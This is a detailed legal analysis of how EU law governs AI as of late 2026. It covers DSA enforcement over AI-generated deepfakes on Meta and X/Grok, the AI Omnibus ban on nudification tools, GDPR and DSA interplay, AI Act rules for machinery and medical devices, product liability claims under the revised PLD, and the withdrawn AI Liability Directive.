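The DSA can still hold a large platform responsible for fakes it did not make. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta neither assessed nor reduced this risk properly. The Commission did not have to prove who made each fake or whether the generator had marked it. But the case has been open since April 2024, and Meta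 can still contest the findings.

### Grok and the ban on sexual deepfakes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to undress people in ordinary photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Several authorities responded under different laws. The Commission opened a DSA investigation in January 2026, because X is a very large platform. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a GDPR inquiry in February, because the images involved personal data. Prosecutors in Paris added the images to an existing criminal investigation of X. The AI Act played little part, since it did not yet ban such tools and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

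Vergnolle argues that the DSA should have been enough. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In her analysis, Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She therefore doubts that Europe needs new provisions more than it needs to enforce existing ones. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

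Her criticism of X is persuasive, but the DSA's strictest duties do not apply to every tool. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok.com in June, months after Grok's developer, xAI, announced restrictions. Grok.com is a separate website, so whether the DSA requires it to be assessed depends on the disputed meaning of "related system".

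The European Union's AI Omnibus closed part of this gap by banning the tools used to make such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Nobody may market a system intended to produce this material, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by deliberately making the material. Fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

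According to its preamble, the ban does not cover realistic partial nudity that neither reveals intimate parts nor depicts sexual activity. A tool that generates images of a stranger in a bikini without her consent may therefore fall outside the ban, leaving her to rely on the GDPR, the DSA or national law.

Enforcing the ban on AI "nudification" apps will probably require both laws. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban's effect, but enforcement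 does face obstacles.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, counting search results for material that had been deleted or may never have existed. It found manipulated images of eight members still online. Most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, where the DSA's strongest duties do not apply. The paper also criticises the EU for having no fixed removal deadline, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

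### What a platform knows

A platform that learns of illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it loses the *hosting exemption*, its protection from liability under Article 6 DSA. The exemption covers content that users supply, so it probably does not protect a platform when its own chatbot generates and posts an illegal image.

Checks under the AI Act could produce such knowledge. Suppose a platform offers an image generator and monitors it for misuse, as the new ban may require, and an employee comes across a fake nude that a user has posted. Article 7 DSA preserves the exemption for companies that search for illegal content in good faith or take steps necessary to comply with EU law, including the AI Act. But once the employee has recognised the image as illegal, the platform must still remove it quickly.

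General statistics on misuse would not have the same effect, because knowing that some users break the law is different from knowing about a particular image. The effect of an automated alert that no employee has read is less clear. Article 7 therefore narrows the gap that Graux and colleagues identified between the AI Act and the exemption, but does not close it.

Data protection law can make the exemption irrelevant. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2025, an anonymous user of a Romanian classifieds site posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

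The Court held that the site's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, the operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the advertiser was the person concerned. If the advertiser was someone else, the operator had to refuse publication unless the person concerned had explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applied. The operator could not use the hosting exemption to avoid responsibility for breaking the GDPR. The case concerned the exemption in the older e-Commerce Directive, but the DSA keeps essentially the same rule.

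The DSA and the GDPR come close to conflicting here. Removal within an hour is quick by the DSA's standards but was too late under the GDPR. Sites would also find it hard to identify sensitive advertisements before publication without checking all of them, and Article 8 DSA rules out a general duty to monitor users' content. The judgment may not extend to every platform, because the Court relied partly on terms that let the site reuse advertisements for its own purposes, but many social networks have similar terms. If the judgment applies to them, they may have to screen for sexual deepfakes before anyone complains.

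### Using one law to enforce another

The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, which became final on 17 September 2026, add a DPIA to the two assessments in the table. A very large platform that identifies systemic risks will probably need one. A chatbot on such a platform could therefore require a DSA assessment, a model assessment and a DPIA, although some of the work serves more than one purpose. For example, collecting less personal data can also reduce systemic risks. The EDPB adds that a recommender system may make an automated "decision" under the GDPR if it seriously affects someone, which could matter to a professional network that chooses which jobs people see.

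German regulators had already used the GDPR and the DSA together against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China and asked it in May 2025 to stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply, so in June the commissioner, in coordination with the authorities of three other German states, reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 DSA.

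The approach is useful against a company with no office in the EU, where a GDPR fine may be hard to collect. However, a DSA notice requires the app stores only to make a decision, not to agree with the notice, so two private companies had to judge a difficult question about data transfers. The EDPB considers that authorities' duty to cooperate also means that data protection authorities and DSA regulators should consult each other.

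### One supervisor, several investigations

Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. Its authority covers the providers of these systems, but it covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. For example, if an employer outside the group uses a professional network's ranking tool, a national authority still supervises that employer.

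The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company's commitments binding. It can also impose fines, including periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

The Commission now supervises these systems under both the AI Act and the DSA, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The AI Omnibus's preamble names the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits as the "first point of entry" for this supervision. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, but the AI Office can still open its own case afterwards.

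This reduces parallel investigations without ending them. If another Grok scandal occurred today, the Commission could investigate X's risk assessment under the DSA while the AI Office investigated the missing safeguards under the AI Act. The Irish data protection authority and the Paris prosecutors would keep their own powers. X might also have to hand over the same documents twice, even if it agreed to let the Commission reuse them across the two laws, because Article 75a(8) restricts the use of information the AI Office collects to AI Act purposes and mentions no exception for consent.

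Companies have some protection against double punishment. Under the preamble, authorities are to take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. This fits the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *bpost* (C-117/20). Under that judgment, two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate closely and the overall penalty is proportionate.

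## The AI Act, product safety law and product liability

Some AI systems can physically injure people. Suppose a furniture factory installs a robot arm that lifts boards onto a saw table. A camera and a trained model should stop the arm when somebody comes too close, but if the model fails to detect a worker, the arm can hit her. EU law has safety rules that the manufacturer must meet before selling the robot, and liability rules that determine who pays if it injures someone anyway.

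### Safety checks before sale

Under sectoral product law, manufacturers prove a product's safety before sale through a *conformity assessment*, a documented check against the legal requirements. For riskier products, the assessment involves a *notified body*, an independent testing body approved by a member state. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the sectoral law requires a third-party assessment of that product.

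How the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the relevant sectoral law. Section A now contains 11 laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by these laws, but Article 43(3) makes the requirements part of the product's existing conformity assessment. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans can have one notified body examine both its clinical evidence and its training data. The company can also add AI risks to its existing risk and quality management systems.

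Section B covers cars, aircraft and trains, among other things. For these products, the AI Act's requirements have no direct effect, and the EU has to write similar ones into each sectoral law. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Omnibus, this is expected to happen "in due course".

The AI Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that plans the robot's fastest route, for example, counts if a bad route could swing the arm into somebody. Manufacturers will therefore still have to analyse what happens when such AI fails.

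### Machinery moves to Section B

The AI Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to the robot. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can veto. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

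Manufacturers argue that they should not have to read two laws to design one safety system. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has rules for safety systems that learn. It requires certain safety data to be kept for a year, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The AI Omnibus's preamble is not quite consistent on whether the laws overlap. One recital says the two laws "might lead to overlaps", while another describes the AI Act as complementing sectoral laws "without duplicating them".

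EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* correctly concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, but Section A did not require one either. The actual benefit is a single set of requirements. Notified bodies for machinery also do not need a second approval under the AI Act, whereas those for Section A products must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

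The main objection to the move is that some protections may disappear. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and employers to inform workers before using one. Article 26 would not apply to Section B products, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. The furniture factory would still have duties under workplace safety law, including a duty to consult workers about new technology, but these are not specific to AI.

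Fundamental rights are a less pressing problem for most machinery. The delegated acts can add only "health and safety requirements", but these are enough to deal with a camera that often fails to recognise workers with dark skin. They are less suited to a machine that also rates how fast people work. Annex III lists rating workers as a use, and the AI Omnibus has a rule for Annex III systems that are also safety components of Section A products, but it does not clearly settle what happens when the product falls under Section B.

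### The other products

For Section A products, the Commission has a more limited power under Article 2(13) to give sectoral law priority. Sectoral law must match the protection provided by each AI Act duty it displaces, and overall protection must not fall. Strict rules on a lift's brakes, for example, would not justify dropping human oversight of its AI. The power covers the technical requirements and most duties of providers, importers and distributors, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A hospital that deploys a medical device would therefore keep its duties even if the Commission removed some of the manufacturer's.

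The drawback is that the process is slow, because the Commission has to compare the laws duty by duty. Its deadline of 2 August 2027 leaves manufacturers only a year before the requirements apply. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of requirements are due the day before.

Medical devices could follow machinery into Section B. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the two medical device regulations there as part of a wider reform of those laws. The AI Omnibus did not make this change, and its preamble still lists both regulations as Section A laws. Under the Omnibus as it stands, AI in medical devices will have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly from August 2028.

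The case for moving medical devices to Section B is similar to that for machinery, since manufacturers already have to provide clinical evidence and notified bodies examine much medical software. But the AI Act has detailed rules on training data, while the medical device regulations focus on whether the finished device performs as intended. A skin cancer detector could perform well on average but badly on dark skin. The move would be safe only if the medical rules included an equivalent check on training data.

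### A claim for compensation, step by step

Suppose the factory's robot, sold in February 2027, breaks a worker's arm that spring. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets her claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless.

She first has to identify a product and someone liable for it. Software is a product whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately, although the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If another company made the faulty vision model, she can claim against that company too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as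 a manufacturer.

Next, she needs a type of damage that the PLD covers:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

She can claim her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for her pain where national law allows it. The factory cannot claim for its saw table, because only natural persons have a right to compensation and the table is professional property. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old 500-euro deductible for private property disappears.

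She must then prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 allows the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must take trade secrets into account. The court may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters because raw output from a vision model would mean little to her or to a judge.

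Article 10 lets the court presume a defect in four situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage;
- proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the worker shows that a defect is likely.

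The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, or if causation is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the robot moved while the worker stood in full view of its camera, the presumption for obvious malfunctions may be enough, without anyone having to explain how the model works.

The manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for AI, because models sometimes fail in ways their developers did not anticipate. A contract cannot take away the worker's rights, but she must sue within three years of when she knew, or should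 have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. In most cases her claim also expires ten years after the sale.

### Which AI Act breaches count?

A breach of the AI Act triggers the presumption of defect only if the duty breached is a mandatory product safety requirement and aims to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The PLD does not list the duties that qualify, and no court has decided which ones do. Based on the PLD's wording, the requirements on accuracy, robustness, risk management and human oversight seem likely to qualify when a system injures someone. The PLD's preamble gives an example of a qualifying breach, a product that lacks a logging function required by law.

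Breaching other duties would probably not trigger the presumption. Registering a system in the EU database does not make it safer, and a deployer's failure to train staff is not a fault in the product. Breaching data quality requirements may trigger it, depending on the harm. If poor training data made the robot fail to detect people, the requirement protects against injury, but if poor data only affected who got a job, the PLD would not cover the damage anyway. Breaching a voluntary technical standard would not trigger the presumption, although it could still be evidence of a defect.

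Moving machinery to Section B may make a claim simpler. Once the Commission has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the injured worker can rely on a breach of that regulation, which is plainly a product safety law. She won't have to argue about which parts of the AI Act qualify.

### The gap in timing

The PLD applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May. The AI Act's high-risk requirements for products start almost 20 months later. Until then, those requirements are not mandatory, so an injured person probably cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption. This is an inference from the wording and dates of the two laws, not a court ruling.

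The worker can still rely on the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. The presumptions based on missing evidence, obvious malfunction and excessive difficulty also remain available, because they do not depend on the AI Act. The AI Act's bans already apply, so a person who suffers psychological harm from an illegally manipulative chatbot might argue that the relevant ban is a safety requirement. That argument is less certain, because the bans also protect interests other than safety.

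For some products the gap will last well beyond 2028. Under the AI Omnibus, if a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Someone injured in 2031 by a newly sold lift with an old AI design could therefore bring a PLD claim but could not rely on those requirements in it.

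The PLD also leaves products sold before 9 December 2026 under the old liability rules. Those rules have no comparable disclosure requirements or presumptions, and lawyers disagreed over whether they covered software sold on its own. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Retraining the vision model in a robot sold in 2025 could have this effect.

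### Where the directive is national law

Many member states are likely to miss the 9 December deadline for writing the PLD into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress.

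Germany's Bundestag has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Germany brings the known total to four countries, though others may also have finished since the summer. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

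A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that has not yet transposed the PLD, the injured worker could not rely directly on Article 9 or 10 against the manufacturer. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the PLD as far as possible, and she might be able to claim damages from the state for its delay.

National rules will also differ after transposition, even though the PLD generally forbids stricter or weaker ones. The PLD lets countries depart from the defence of undiscoverable defects, and Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany mostly keeps it. Finland and Sweden also propose wording for the presumptions that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties", a change the PLD does not expressly allow. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026)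 warns that such differences may lead claimants to sue in whichever country favours them most.

### Three victims

The injured worker has a good claim under the PLD, but someone who is denied a job by biased software, or whose data a company misuses, has to rely mainly on other laws.

| | Worker injured by a robot | Applicant rejected by biased software | Person whose data a company misused |
|---|---|---|---|
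| PLD | Yes, without proof of fault | No, except possibly for medically recognised psychological harm | Only for destroyed or corrupted private data |
| Article 82 GDPR | Not for the injury as such | Only if a GDPR breach caused damage | Yes |
| National fault rules | Possible against anyone whose carelessness contributed, though accident insurance often limits claims against employers | Possible, but proof is hard | Possible, but usually harder than Article 82 |

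National fault rules matter in the injured worker's case mainly if someone other than the manufacturer contributed to the accident, such as a maintenance company that disabled the camera. Under the Product Liability Directive, that company's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, although her own carelessness could.

The rejected applicant's loss of a job opportunity is not damage under the PLD, whose preamble rules out claims based only on discrimination or financial loss. Article 82 GDPR covers financial and non-material damage, but she must show that a breach of the GDPR caused her loss. If the city let the software reject her without meaningful human involvement, it may have broken the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Showing that this caused her loss could still be hard, because a fair process might also have rejected her.

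The applicant's best claim is probably against the city under discrimination law. EU equality rules require an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant shows facts that suggest it. Finding those facts is difficult when she cannot see how the software ranked others. She may have no comparable claim against the vendor. If the software runs entirely on the city's servers, the vendor may not be a controller or processor of her data either. The AI Act lets her complain to an authority but gives her no right to compensation.

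A person whose data a company misused can sue the controller under Article 82 of the GDPR, and in some cases the processor. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. A company that broke the rules escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Awards can be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that around EUR 100 could be appropriate for mere loss of control over the data.

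### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the PLD. The directive would have made it easier to win claims under national fault rules, including claims by businesses and claims for harm that the PLD does not cover, but it would not have created liability without fault.

The proposal's two main tools were disclosure orders and a presumption of causation. Courts could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim sued. If a defendant refused during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output if the victim proved the fault, the link between the fault and the output was reasonably likely, and the output caused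 the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where that link was excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the Council. Supporters of withdrawal argued that the PLD already covered the most serious physical harm, and that companies should not face another new law before anyone had experience with the AI Act. The proposal's tools also depended heavily on AI Act duties that did not yet apply.

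Opponents, including Parliament's lead negotiator Axel Voss, warned that victims and companies would face 27 different national systems. Consumer groups added that the PLD mainly targets manufacturers, although harm can also come from how a deployer uses AI. In his liability study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, law professor Andrea Bertolini favoured a stronger solution, under which liability for high-risk AI would apply regardless of fault.

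The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the injured worker or the person whose data a company misused. The rejected applicant loses more, mainly in any claim against the vendor, because discrimination law already helps her against the city. The proposal might have helped most where neither data protection nor discrimination law applies. If a bank's software wrongly classes a small company as insolvent and the company loses its credit line, it cannot claim compensation under the PLD or Article 82. It has to rely on its contract or on national fault rules, without the disclosure rights and presumptions the proposal would have added.
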